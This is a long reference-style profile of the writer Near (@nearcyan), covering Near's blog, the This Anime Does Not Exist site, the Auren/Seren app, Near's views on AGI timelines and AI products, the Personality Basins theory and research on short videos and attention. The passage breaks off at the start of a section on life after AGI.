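# Near (@nearcyan): writing on AGI, personality and life after AGI

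## Who is Near, and who pays attention?

Near is a pseudonymous technology writer who posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @nearcyan and keeps a personal website, near.blog. Near has published little biographical information, but writes "I work in AI in San Francisco" in the essay *Where are the builders?* and mentions "my company" in another essay without naming it. The website contains essays, practical guides, a long list of recommended reading and a few posts that Near copied over from X.

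Near writes mainly about how technology changes what people want. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, interests Near mostly for that reason. Researchers and founders in San Francisco produce many forecasts of life after AGI, and Near thinks most of these wrongly assume that people will stay the same as the technology changes. *The Future Is Weird* makes that case, and *Personality Basins* offers a theory of how surroundings shape a person.

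Much of the material comes from Near's own adolescence. At 12, Near thought the highest-status person in the world was Zezima, the top-ranked player of the online game RuneScape. At 13, Near started playing World of Warcraft, another online game, and played it for years. At 14, Near would have "killed for a tech internship" but didn't know how to get one, so Near studied alone for a computer-networking certificate. Near still went straight to the games after getting home, and for several years averaged 14 hours a day on screens. Near now thinks it would have been better to leave home years earlier. One person's history is poor evidence about a generation, and Near concedes that friends who played for eight to sixteen hours a day were an unusual sample. But this history explains why the essays draw their examples from games and social media feeds far more often than from laboratories.

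### Borrowed vocabulary

Near describes people in the language of machine learning, and two terms recur. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Training then rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly, so behaviour that pleases the raters becomes more common.

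The second term, gradient update, means a single small step in such training. For each of the model's adjustable numbers, the training program calculates which direction of change would improve the score, then moves the number slightly that way. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the number moves. Millions of these steps turn a network that produces noise into one that writes essays.

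Near uses the term "gradient update" for any experience that changes a person, and "RLHF" for the way other people's reactions train someone's habits. In *Take More Flights*, a short piece urging young readers to travel, Near writes that "the real updates to your gradients" come from contact with the outside world, not from reading online. Near also tells readers of near.blog not to take the comparisons with deep learning too literally.

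This way of talking will be familiar to readers of TPOT ("this part of Twitter"), a loose network of accounts interested in technology, rationality, psychology and self-experiment. TPOT has no membership list, so placing anyone in it is a judgment about resemblance. Near's interests match it closely, and Near also took up the network's habit of meeting online acquaintances in person. In a note recommending the blogger Alexey Guzey's essay on why people should join Twitter, Near recalls spending a trip meeting people found on the site and enjoying everyone's company. Near had only a few hundred followers at the time. Near doesn't claim the label in any of this, so it is safer to say that Near writes for TPOT's readers than that Near belongs to it.

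### The blog and its influences

Near writes about many subjects besides AGI on near.blog. One post explains how to cool a bed with a water-filled mattress topper, a fish-tank chiller and a small pump for $382, about an eighth of Near's estimate of the price of a popular commercial version. Another proposes a private holiday for each month, including a Belief Audit Day for writing down cherished beliefs and trying to falsify them. Near also gives personal finance tips and recommends reading one-star reviews first, since some are more informative than all the positive ones.

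Near's post on Kalshi, a US prediction market for trading contracts on future events, shows how Near works. Kalshi sets a betting limit for each market and had filed these limits with its federal regulator in 702 inconsistently formatted PDFs. Near used Anthropic's Claude to extract the limits into one searchable table, and reports that the coding and the blog post took fifteen minutes in total. Most limits were $25,000, though some larger markets allowed $7 million or $50 million.

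Near explains in the post that Near needed the limits as the "second-highest user on the Kalshi leaderboard". The ranking is self-reported, and Near does not say whether it measured profit or trading volume. It shows that Near bets on forecasts as well as writing them. It is not good evidence for Near's predictions about culture in the 2030s, because a market contract has fixed wording and a settlement date, and most of Near's long-range predictions have neither.

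*Types of Memetic Information* sorts information by what happens to its value as more people learn it. The colour of the sky is "memetic-invariant" because the fact is equally valuable however many people know it. Trust in a currency is "memetic-cooperative", since each additional believer makes the money more useful to everyone else. A tip about an underpriced stock is "memetic-competitive" because buyers who act on it push the price up. People who hold competitive information have reason to keep it quiet, so Near concludes that it will be hard to find on social media and can survive only in small communities with some barrier to entry. By that reasoning, a widely shared post is unlikely to contain the most valuable thing its author knows.

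Near publishes a reading list of influences on near.blog, last updated in mid-2025. "Much of my most-cherished knowledge is from blog posts or internet comments", Near writes above it. The list begins with Scott Alexander, who writes about psychiatry, rationality and how science works. Next is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous researcher and essayist, with pieces on melatonin, nicotine and the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI models improve greatly when developers simply add data and computing power. Near also picks a 2015 post by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, about a small neural network that learned to imitate Shakespeare and the source code of the Linux operating system. The list includes everything by Scott Aaronson except his writing on quantum complexity theory, which Near admits to not understanding.

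The rest of the list is mostly about money and companies. Matt Levine and Patrick McKenzie write about finance; Paul Graham, Patrick Collison and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, write about start-ups and ambition. Richard Ngo worked on AGI safety at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, and one part of *The Future Is Weird* starts from a post by Ngo. Near names no favourites by Ngo because much of Ngo's writing is on Twitter and Near wanted a way to archive it first.

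Near credits *Personality Basins* to several of Alexander's essays, including *Trapped Priors*, and to Kevin Simler's *Personality: The Body in Society*, which treats personality as a strategy for making the most of one's lot in life. Near acknowledges that the ideas resemble existing ones and presents the machine-learning analogy as the new part.

### A website and an app

Near's best-documented project is This Anime Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated anime pictures that opened on 19 January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Near put the site together and hosted it. A developer called Aydao made the image model by training a version of the image generator StyleGAN2 on a large collection of anime art. Obormot wrote the code for the endless scrolling grid, and Gwern supplied datasets and the technical write-up. Gwern credits the site to "nearcyan et al 2021" in *‘Danbooru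 AI’ directory*.

Near's contribution included a "creativity slider", which controls how far the model can stray from its most typical output. Most image generators of this kind produce incoherent pictures when this setting is too high. Aydao's output stayed unusually coherent, so Near gave each picture a page showing eighteen versions of it, at settings from 0.3 to 2.0. As the setting rose, colours and shading often improved, and sometimes one character split into several.

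According to near.blog's *This Anime Does Not Exist*, Near generated 1.8 million pictures for the site in advance on a single rented graphics processor, for about $95. The site served them as ordinary files and ran no model while people browsed. Two years of the domain name cost $110, and faster delivery cost another $20. The first day on Amazon's servers ran up more than $1,000 in bandwidth charges, which Near covered with credits.

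The site answered over 100 million requests on that first day. Near puts the number of visitors in the hundreds of thousands, far below the number of requests because one screen of the grid loads many pictures. Visitors came at first mainly from the United States and Russia, then from Japan, through Twitter, the forum Hacker News and Japanese sites such as Gigazine. Near ended the write-up by urging technically minded readers to specialise in machine learning, saying it would have the largest impact of any field and pay the most.

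There is less evidence about Auren, an AI conversation app for people working on their habits, relationships and emotional well-being. People often link Near to the app, which Apple's App Store now lists as Seren, though customer reviews and the support address still use the old name. The seller is Elysian Technologies, Inc. The listing includes no individual's name, and Near's blog mentions "my company" without naming it, so neither the listing nor the blog establishes that Near founded the app.

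### The audience

Near's posts on X circulate beyond Near's followers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, has quoted them. An AI news digest has also tagged both Near and the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng in one issue.

Near has also used X to criticise companies that make AI products. In a post of 11 March 2024, copied to near.blog as *LLMs are strangely-shaped tools*, Near argued that AI products resembled one another partly because their makers lacked "the right connection between research teams and product teams". Near works in the same city and industry as these companies, and draws on that position in writing about them. *The Future Is Weird* starts from forecasts by leaders of the laboratories and start-ups, which Near has read and discussed. Near mostly accepts their forecasts about the technology but rejects those about society. Near also teases friends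 in San Francisco for asking what would happen if people spent hours a day talking to AIs, as if this were hypothetical. Near writes that those friends have well-paid jobs they love, plenty of company and little idea of how an average young American lives.

A quotation in a newsletter is good evidence that people who follow AI closely read Near and that some of them find the phrasing worth passing on, but it doesn't show that Near influences them. Evidence of influence would be a laboratory changing a policy, or a forecaster revising a prediction, and naming Near as the reason. In the clearest example on record, which is much smaller, another blogger names near.blog as a major inspiration for building a personal website and recommends its reading list. The success of This Anime Does Not Exist is hard to credit to Near alone, since visitors came for pictures made by Aydao's model. Near also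 didn't seek the largest possible readership for every essay. *The Future Is Weird* first appeared unlisted and unfinished, with a request for comments.

Near has misgivings about audiences. *Personality Basins* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said he stayed off Twitter because dependence on a crowd's approval "can destroy your mind". Near stayed on Twitter, but blocked it, closed Messenger and set the phone to night mode to write *Where are the builders?* at one in the morning.

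## When does Near expect AGI, and what does Near say about AI products?

Near has not given an estimate of when AGI will arrive. In the March 2024 post on near.blog about "strangely-shaped" tools, Near reported expecting AGI later than Near had a few years before, partly because so few companies had managed to build good products on language models.

### Strangely shaped tools

Researchers made language models by training networks to predict text and then experimenting with reinforcement learning, and the models picked up whatever abilities improved their scores. They learned some chemistry, French and programming from predicting text, because people write about all of them. Nobody chose how good the models would be at each subject, whereas someone who designs a screwdriver or a car starts with a job and works out a shape that suits it.

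Companies therefore have to discover by trial what a model can do. Near's list of known faults includes poor search, high running costs and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Near thinks there are many subtler weaknesses that few tinkerers ever notice, and that some strengths are also undiscovered. Under these conditions, companies can easily mistake an early version of a product for a nearly finished one.

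Near's first example of a trap is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. Developers build agents by connecting a model to ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, runs each command the model writes and returns the result so the model can write the next one. Near warned that developers could spend months perfecting this software and never reach the reliability they hoped for.

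Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% per step, the chance is below 1%. Good scaffolding can catch some errors, for instance by retrying a failed command, but it can't supply judgment that the model lacks.

The second trap Near describes is long-term memory built only on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical RAG system splits past conversations into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user writes a new message, the system converts it the same way, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the text the model reads. Near found this "just tempting enough to try", but the results were disappointing.

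Near doesn't explain the disappointment, but the method has an obvious weakness because a passage can be important without resembling the user's latest message. Someone who asks for help planning a holiday may have mentioned a month ago that they were about to lose their job, and a search for passages about holidays could easily miss that. Other facts, such as a user's habit of abandoning every new plan after two weeks, aren't in any single passage.

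Near names two consumer successes, the image generator Midjourney and the AI search engine Perplexity. Near complained that competitors were copying such winners instead of exploring the many things nobody had built yet, and expected most AI products to keep attacking the same problems with the same methods. But companies copied successful products long before language models existed, so the copying is weak evidence that the technology has a strange shape. Near's more specific complaint about buttons was that many services had launched a feature called just "AI" and decorated it with magic wands and glitter emoji. Near took this as a sign that the designers had no idea how to convey what the feature was for.

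### Longer timelines, but no date

Near connects products to AGI only in the last few lines of the post. Near writes that the trouble with products is related to "some of the reasons" for the longer timelines, and that AGI is "quite literally the opposite" of a strangely shaped tool.

The missing reasoning is probably that AGI can't have large gaps in its abilities, so a system's weakest abilities decide whether it qualifies. A system that drafts excellent contracts but forgets the client by the next morning can't do a lawyer's job. Near observed that much of post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, already went into fixing such faults, and that this was hard even for the major labs. On this reasoning, if developers must find and fix the gaps one by one, the last few could take a long time.

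The argument depends mostly on that "if". A forecast needs a rate of improvement, which can't be inferred from a model's unevenness at one moment. Developers may close many gaps at once by training a larger model or changing their training methods. An uneven model that is very good at programming can also help researchers fix its other faults.

Near partly blames the product shortage on the companies copying one another and connecting their research teams poorly with their product teams. The more these habits explain the shortage, the weaker it is as evidence of how far the models are from AGI.

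Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), drew the same conclusion as Near from evidence that largely avoids this difficulty. By June 2025 Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the show, to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. These short, self-contained language tasks ought to suit a language model, and Patel wasn't working inside a badly organised company. Getting useful work out of the models was still hard enough to lengthen Patel's timelines. Patel also rejects the theory that stodgy managers are why large companies have been slow to transform their work with AI, and thinks the models lack some fundamental capabilities. Patel's experience is better evidence that the problem lay in the models, but it doesn't show how quickly developers would fix it.

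*The Future Is Weird*, an essay on near.blog, doesn't give a year for AGI either. It is about the world after "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Near generally agrees with "narrow-yet-strong" predictions about capability, for example that AI will make it much faster to create software, medicines and companies. This is compatible with the 2024 post. Near can expect large changes soon and AGI later, because AI can be powerful enough in a few areas to transform an economy but still too uneven to count as AGI.

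Near comes closest to giving a date in the essay when saying that popular culture will lose touch with reality much faster between 2025 and 2030, "if we last that long". That last phrase may be a real worry about catastrophe before 2030 or just gallows humour, so it shouldn't be turned into a probability. "Longer" is also hard to interpret without Near's earlier estimate, since it could mean a move from 2027 to 2032 or from 2040 to 2060.

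### What happened to the agent trap

Near called agents a trap "for now", and expected AI products to become more interesting later in 2024 and especially in 2025. That was a good forecast. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that people had talked about coding agents for years, but they became feasible only in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex. The user describes a change to a program once, and the agent writes and tests the code. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

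Goedecke's explanation supports Near's warning about scaffolding. Goedecke compares asking a model to press one button with asking it to press a hundred in a particular order. Each press is easy for a person, so a chatbot that can do only one is of little use. Agents became useful when models could complete the whole sequence. In the arithmetic above, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore make an agent reliable when months of work on scaffolding could not. Some developers who struggled with unreliable agents in 2024 would have done better to wait a year.

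Programming also suits AI agents unusually well. As Goedecke points out, tests make it easy to check a change to a program, so an agent can notice and correct a mistake before it ruins the task. Business strategy and marriage advice have no comparable test. Near's Kalshi project shared some of this advantage because anyone could check a limit Claude had extracted against the original PDF.

The progress of coding agents supports the qualifier "for now" but weakens the case for longer timelines. Unreliable agents were one of Near's two main examples of a product trap in March 2024, and within about a year model developers had made agents practical for programming. Other faults may take longer to fix, particularly where results are hard to check. Still, anyone who had moved their AGI estimate later because agents didn't work in 2024 had good reason to move it earlier again by 2026.

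Near's complaint that there are too few hit AI products has held up better. Even after coding agents had begun to work, Goedecke counted them as only the third "real" AI product.

### Auren and Seren

Thorsten Ball, in *Joy and Curiosity 34*, a newsletter issue from about spring 2025, credits Near with releasing Auren, an AI app that Apple now lists as Seren. Users message a language model in a window that resembles Apple's iMessage. Ball, who had followed Near for some time, saw nothing new in that. The unusual part was the pair of characters, Auren and Seren, which the launch material described as a new type of entity with "superhuman emotional intelligence, memory, and therapeutic capability". Ball commented, "Bold claims."

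Auren is the gentler of the two characters. The app's page on the launch site Product Hunt, *Auren*, recommends Seren to users who want "tougher pushback". The app can switch between the characters by itself, and one customer asked for a way to turn this off. The current App Store description is more modest than the launch claims and doesn't claim superhuman ability. It presents Seren as a guide for people who are stuck, facing a decision or trying to keep promises to themselves, and offers "hard truths, and tough love" along with encouragement. It cites no trial of whether the app improves well-being.

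The Japanese store page for Elysian Technologies' *Seren* gives the prices. The download is free and "Auren Gold" costs ¥3,000. Users can also buy credits:

| Credits | Price | Price per credit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ¥600 | ¥1.20 |
| 1,000 | ¥1,100 | ¥1.10 |
| 2,000 | ¥2,000 | ¥1.00 |
| 5,000 | ¥5,000 | ¥1.00 |

The page doesn't specify how much conversation a credit buys. Selling credits makes sense for a product with high running costs, one of the faults on Near's 2024 list, because each reply costs the company money. The company also earns more from customers who talk more. That is an awkward incentive for Near, who warns elsewhere about "personality capture", in which people's surroundings shape them to serve someone else's interests. With a flat subscription, the company would profit more from customers who talk less, because they cost less to serve.

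The app mostly avoids the agent trap because it mainly talks and has few tasks to carry out. Customers mention reminders as the exception. A reviewer with ADHD credited the app with better habits and healthier relationships, and called its conversation perhaps the most natural of any AI, but found the reminders "very hit or miss". The model could hold a good conversation, but the product couldn't dependably do a simple job at the right time, which is a small example of what Near described in 2024.

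Memory was harder to avoid, because a guide that forgets last week's resolution can't hold anyone to it. The company advertised "persistent memory" across conversations. One reviewer who used the app for a week and a half, mostly with Seren, was pleasantly surprised by the small details it remembered and noticed only a few lapses.

Another reviewer accused the company of false advertising, saying that memory became much worse as soon as the paid subscription began, that an earlier conversation disappeared, and that only a "scratchpad" of a few opaque notes remained. The developer replied that subscribing doesn't change the memory or the models, and that the free trial is the full product. Both accounts could be honest. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an app may have to drop or compress old messages as a conversation grows. If this began near the end of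 the trial, it would look like a downgrade timed to the payment. No public evidence shows whether this is what happened.

If the reviewer was right about the scratchpad, Auren did not use the RAG-only memory Near had criticised. A model that writes notes as it goes can record a pattern that no single passage contains, such as a user's habit of dropping plans after two weeks. But it has to select details before it is clear which ones will matter, and anything it leaves out is lost unless the app also keeps the old conversations and can search them.

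Notes of this kind also make control over deletion more important, because people tell an app like this about their worst weeks and may later regret sharing something. One otherwise happy customer complained that they couldn't delete any piece of information without deleting the whole account, and called this one of the app's weakest parts. The company promotes the app as private, and its App Store privacy summary lists location, contact details and user content among the data it may link to a customer's identity. That doesn't mean the company sells or misuses the data.

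These reviews come from a handful of people who chose to write them, and the Japanese page had only two ratings. They are useful for finding faults in the product, but they can't support a claim of "therapeutic capability". Testing that claim would require comparing people who used Auren with similar people who didn't.

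## How does Near think technology changes people?

In *Personality Basins* (June 2024), Near argues that people repeat whatever their surroundings reward until they settle into a stable set of habits and preferences. On this view, phones and games change people because they now supply so many of the rewards.

### From feedback to a personality

People start with some inborn traits, try things out, and do more of what goes well and less of what goes badly. Near's example is a tall child with a commanding voice, who finds that confident demands work and grows up confident. A small, soft-voiced child who makes the same demands gets less and tries another approach. Near compares this process to RLHF, with other people's reactions in place of the raters' scores.

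Near pictures the result as a landscape in which every point is a possible personality and lower points are more successful ones. Machine-learning researchers picture their models the same way, with height showing a model's loss, a measure of how badly it performs, and training moving the model downhill. A person also drifts downhill and settles at the bottom of a "personality basin". One child gets praise for sport and becomes a professional footballer, while a scrawny, clever one does well at technical problems and becomes a programmer. Friends, career and tastes then make the basin harder to leave.

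Near thinks this learning is fastest in adolescence, when the brain is most adaptable and the surroundings are new. Adults explore less and mostly rely on the personality they already have. They also can't easily check whether a different personality would have suited them better. For example, someone has to practise for about ten years to find out how good life is as a professional pianist. After two months of lessons, they know only what it is like to be a beginner.

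Near thinks most of the change happens without anyone noticing. People tend to think their taste in music and clothes is innate, so Near suggests they imagine a political party they hate adopting the same taste. Many would start to like the music less, though it would sound the same.

### Personality capture

Unlike a model's training data, the people around a child want things from the child. Near calls it "personality capture" when people shape someone for their own benefit. A school bully who threatens a classmate to get homework done is trying to train the classmate to always give in. Employers want harder work, children want attention and political parties want votes. Near adds that some of this pressure is good for both sides, as in many marriages, close friendships and families.

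Capture is most likely when one side is much more skilled than the other. Companies earn more when people use their apps all day, so they employ thousands of well-paid engineers to make the apps hard to stop using. A ten-year-old playing Minecraft or Roblox has little idea that anyone is doing this.

### Getting out of a basin

Near first advises people who dislike their basin to change their environment, since different surroundings reward different behaviour. Near then suggests raising their "learning rate", which Near thinks happens automatically in a new place. Very strong experiences can also change a person a lot at once. Near lists meditation, drugs, trauma, religious events, love, gambling and sex, and warns that the direction of the change is hard to control. For example, someone who has delusions on a powerful psychedelic may learn from them.

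A simple curve helps to test this advice. The example is this reference's own, not Near's. Let a single number *x* stand for a personality, and let the height of the curve be

(*x*² − 1)² + 0.3*x*

The curve has a shallow basin near *x* = 0.96, at height 0.29, and a deeper one near *x* = −1.04, at height −0.31. A ridge near *x* = 0.08, at height 1.01, separates them. The slope at any point is 4*x*³ − 4*x* + 0.3.

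Suppose a person starts at 1.5 and repeatedly moves downhill by 0.05 times the slope. They go to 1.11, then 1.04, then 1.01, and settle at 0.96, where the slope is zero. They never reach the better basin because they would have to climb the ridge first.

The term 0.3*x* tilts the curve and can represent what the surroundings reward. Raising the coefficient from 0.3 to above 8/(3√3), or about 1.54, removes the shallow basin. The table shows the position of a person who starts at 0.96, moves to surroundings with a different tilt, and later returns.

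| Tilt in the new surroundings | Where the person settles | Where they settle after the tilt returns to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1.6 | −1.16 | −1.04 |

A small change of surroundings shifts the person slightly, and going home reverses it, but a large enough change moves them into the other basin, where they stay even after going home. This supports Near's advice to change environment, but suggests that a small change may have no lasting effect.

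Small steps can also work if something pushes the person against the slope, which is about 1.24 at its steepest. A steady push stronger than that gets them over the ridge, after which they need no more help. With a weaker push, they stall on the way up and slide back when the push ends. Raising the learning rate doesn't move someone at the bottom unless they also get a push or a new tilt, because the rate multiplies a slope of zero.

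Near says lower points on the curve are more successful personalities, but also describes addiction as a very deep basin, meaning one that is hard to escape. This is a flaw in Near's picture, because an addict isn't succeeding in the ordinary sense. The two claims fit together only if "low" means well rewarded by one's present surroundings, which can be very different from living well.

### Depression, addiction and therapy

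Near applies the same picture to mental illness. Near thinks depression is hard to cure because leaving the basin takes a very large update. A drug such as ketamine might provide one by raising the learning rate, but Near thinks this is hard to do reliably. Most techniques in cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, instead repeat a small update for months or years. Addictive drugs deepen the basin that depends on them. A relapse is a slide back to the bottom, and gradually lowering the dose is a series of small updates.

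This is an analogy, and Near offers no clinical trials to support it. It plausibly explains why someone might improve for a few weeks and then slip back when support ends. But it also fits any result, because one can say that the patient crossed the ridge if therapy works and that the push was too weak if it fails. Nobody can measure the ridge beforehand, so a doctor can't use the analogy to choose a treatment.

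It also leaves out causes that have little to do with feedback. An underactive thyroid can cause symptoms of depression, and the remedy is to treat the thyroid. Doctors lower some drug doses gradually because the body has adapted to the drug and needs time to readjust, regardless of what the patient has learned.

### The argument on Hacker News

Readers of the forum Hacker News argued about the essay in November 2024. Many thought Near had taken reinforcement learning much too literally. One compared the essay to astrology and called even the Myers-Briggs personality test more scientific. Another complained that Near never mentions the Big Five, the standard set of traits in personality research.

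Defenders read the essay as a metaphor. One said exercise and healthy eating are steep hills at first, but become easier to keep up once a person is over the top. A commenter who worked in clinical neuroscience thought the broad picture resembled the informal one they already used, and pointed to research linking depression to changes in how people learn from rewards. Another commenter with research experience in the area also liked the essay, but thought the evidence for many such ideas was fairly weak, partly because they are hard to test.

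Near warns readers not to take the comparisons too literally. Near also acknowledges that the theory closely resembles conditioning, the much older idea that rewards and punishments shape behaviour, and mentions the Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal learns to press a lever for food.

The ridge is the most useful thing Near's landscape adds to this older idea. Someone can stay with a habit while knowing of a better one because the steps in between are worse than either. Near's years in World of Warcraft are a good example. Quitting would have meant finding new friends unless the old ones quit too, so the first weeks without the game would have been lonely even if life was better a year later.

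The sharpest dispute was about genetics. Near accepts that genes strongly influence personality but leaves them outside the essay's scope. The theory is meant to help explain why two genetically identical people turn out differently. A critic answered that personality is about 70% genetic, and another reader replied that the critic's source was about IQ. The critic then quoted a finding from the same source that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in personality as those raised together.

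That finding is a problem for Near's claim that parents and schools have a "disproportionately large influence" on who an adolescent becomes. If a shared home mattered that much, the twins who grew up together should have been more alike. The finding is less of a problem for the rest of the theory, since twins in one home can still have different friends and play different games.

When Near advised people to move away and try very different work, one reader joked that global capital had captured Near's personality. The reader then wondered whether everybody is captured by somebody, leaving only a choice between parents, religion and something else. This is a serious difficulty for Near, who defines capture as being shaped against one's own interests but also thinks surroundings create many of a person's wants. At 12, Near wanted a RuneScape party hat, a rare item in the game, more than anything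 else. Near now regards such wants as products of the game, but other surroundings have shaped the adult making that judgment.

Near could answer by pointing to things people need for almost any life they might later choose, such as sleep, health, friends and the ability to stop. A game that deprives a teenager of all of these has harmed them by nearly any standard. It is much harder to say whether a game has captured someone who enjoys it, sleeps well and has friends in it.

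### Where are the builders?

In *Where are the builders?*, Near applies the idea of capture to talented people who spend their best years inside games. One player took seven months to build a version of Minecraft inside Minecraft. It ran on a computer with its own graphics card and screen, made from redstone, an in-game material that carries signals. Another took four months to get the core of the Linux operating system running inside VRChat, a virtual social world. Technology companies pay six-figure salaries for these skills, but Near says people like this sometimes can't find a job because employers reject them for lacking credentials.

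Near gives four reasons why someone might build a graphics card in Minecraft when the chip maker Nvidia would pay $300,000 a year for similar work:

- The game is more fun than the job.
- The game is also more addictive.
- They came across the game before the job.
- They have never heard of the job, can't see how to get it or expect to fail at it.

Near thinks most people who play instead of working do so because they enjoy it, but focuses on other reasons. Near writes that a child who gets a smartphone at ten gives the platforms on it eight years to shape their values before they can legally have a job. That overstates the gap for Americans, since US federal law allows many kinds of work from 14. But the legal right to work may not help much, since Near wanted an internship at that age and didn't get one.

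The essay compares 125,000 US medical students with 140 million monthly Minecraft players, 1,120 times as many. Near admits that the comparison is unequal, and it doesn't measure lost talent. The players live all over the world, many are children, and some are probably US medical students. Someone who plays for an hour a month also counts as much as someone who plays all day.

Near gives a more informative figure for World of Warcraft, finding that about 5% of subscribers left each month and concluding that the typical subscriber stayed for over a year. If that rate is constant, the share remaining after *n* months is 0.95^*n*, which falls to half after about 13.5 months, so Near's conclusion follows. But new customers often leave faster than established ones, so the typical person who signed up may have stayed for less time. Subscribers also spend only a small part of the year playing.

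The builders may have lost less than Near supposes. In *From Indy to Ubiquity*, Murphy (2023) studied computers that players built inside Minecraft, and describes the game as a way to program and visualise computing systems. Seven months on a redstone computer could be good training for a hardware engineer. Near's examples are videos of finished projects, which don't show what the builders did for a living or went on to do.

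Near also expects average agency to fall. In this essay, agency means roughly the ability to choose one's own projects and carry them out. Near expects the fall because companies keep getting better at holding people's attention, which leaves less time for anything else. At the same time, generative AI lets a few determined people do much more than before, as microchips and venture capital did earlier. Near expected working AI agents to let such people do even more, and noted that many people predict a one-person billion-dollar company within a decade or two.

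The claim about the ceiling is easier to defend, because coding agents now let one person do work that used to need a team. The claim about the average depends on what apps replace, and Near counts hours in apps without tracking what people stopped doing. Someone who gives up a band or a sports club for TikTok has probably lost some agency, but someone who gives up the same hours of television hasn't obviously lost any.

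Near also asks why fewer founders in their twenties seem headed for the success of Mark Zuckerberg, who was 28 when Facebook went public at a $104 billion valuation. Perhaps the next generation is busy playing games, has too little empty time for original ideas, or has watched so much TikTok that it can no longer concentrate long enough to build anything. A handful of famous founders is too small a sample to establish a decline, let alone its cause, but researchers have studied short videos and attention directly.

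### Do short videos damage attention?

In *The Future Is Weird*, Near describes how the damage might occur. Meditation involves holding one state of mind for a long time. Near calls short videos "anti-meditation" because they keep redirecting the viewer with arrows, sound effects, pop-ups and fast camera movements.

Heavy viewers of short videos tend to have worse attention. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of short-video use, with 98,299 participants in total. According to a summary by the health website FoundMyFitness, heavier use was moderately associated with poorer cognition overall, most clearly with poorer attention and inhibitory control, the ability to suppress impulses and stay on a task. There was no reliable association with reasoning.

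The magazine Reason (2025) objected that not all 71 studies dealt with cognition, under the heading "14 Chinese Studies Find TikTok Addicts Are Addicted to TikTok". The joke points to a real measurement problem. A questionnaire about addiction to short videos may ask whether people struggle to stop watching, and those with poor self-control will tend to say yes. Comparing their answers with their scores on a self-control test then partly measures the same thing twice.

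*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under. Heavy use was associated with more inattention (β ≈ 0.30) and more impulsivity (β ≈ 0.25). If these are standardised coefficients, as is usual, someone one standard deviation above average in use would score about 0.3 standard deviations above average in inattention. That difference is large enough to matter across a population, but it is a poor guide to any one teenager's attention, since many heavy viewers will concentrate better than many light ones.

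The evidence behind those numbers is poor. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and the other 30 as very low. No study used logs from phones or apps, so all relied on people's own estimates of their viewing. Researchers set the threshold for excessive use at anywhere from two hours a day to more than seven. The review also gives two different totals for the number of participants, 46,912 and 29,600.

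About 88% of the studies were also cross-sectional, meaning they measured viewing and attention at a single time, so they can't show which came first. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* gives the opposite explanation to Near's, in which people with weak control of their attention find it harder to ignore a notification or leave a feed. The videos may then weaken their attention further. If both effects occur, the correlation exaggerates the harm videos do, but some of the harm is still real.

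Researchers could avoid this problem by running experiments in which they decide who watches, and Ebster and colleagues call for more of them. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism to test. It argues that frequent switching between videos disrupts the sustained attention people need in order to remember to do what they had planned. A brief lapse after watching some videos would still be very different from the years of lost concentration Near has in mind.

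How often people open short videos may matter more than how long they watch. In *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* (2026), medical students who opened them more often had lower attention control, with a moderate effect size, but total viewing time made no significant difference. This fits Near's emphasis on constant switching, but it could also be because distractible students reach for their phones more often.

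Some evidence suggests that heavy viewers can improve. *An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students* (2025) found that students who overused short videos had poorer sustained attention than other students on two tests, by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.42 and 0.38). The researchers then randomly assigned overusers to Tai Chi or a comparison group. Tai Chi improved sustained attention by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49), but the benefit shrank after the classes ended. In Near's terms, the classes pushed the students up the side of the basin but not over the ridge. A simpler explanation is that attention, like physical fitness, needs regular exercise.

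Ebster and colleagues excluded gaming platforms from their review, so their results don't cover Minecraft or World of Warcraft. A slower response on an attention test also doesn't show that someone has given up on starting a company. To test Near's explanation for the missing founders, researchers would need to measure children's attention and ambitions before they get phones, record what they do on those phones, and follow them into their twenties.

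## What does Near expect life after AGI to be like?

Near expects people after AGI to spend most of their lives inside digital content and to want things that would seem strange today. The argument in *The Future Is Weird* has four steps:

1. Culture follows technology.
2. People spend a growing share of their time on digital content.
3. Successful content loses touch with reality, which Near calls "decoherence".
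4. The people and cultures that consume this content lose touch with reality too.

Near concludes that the lives of future humans will have "almost nothing to do with base reality", meaning the physical and social world outside the screen. Near sets aside brain implants and genetic engineering, because the argument is about what will happen even if human bodies stay the same.

Near probably wrote the undated essay on near.blog in late 2024, though the first half of 2025 is also possible. The essay gives a figure for "last year" from an analysis of the accounts of OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. The filing list in Companies House's *FENIX INTERNATIONAL LIMITED* shows that the parent company filed its 2023 accounts on 5 September 2024. A week later, the trade site Tubefilter's *60% of OnlyFans creators' revenue comes from single purchases, not subscriptions* (2024)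 called the analysis recent.

### Today's wants in tomorrow's people

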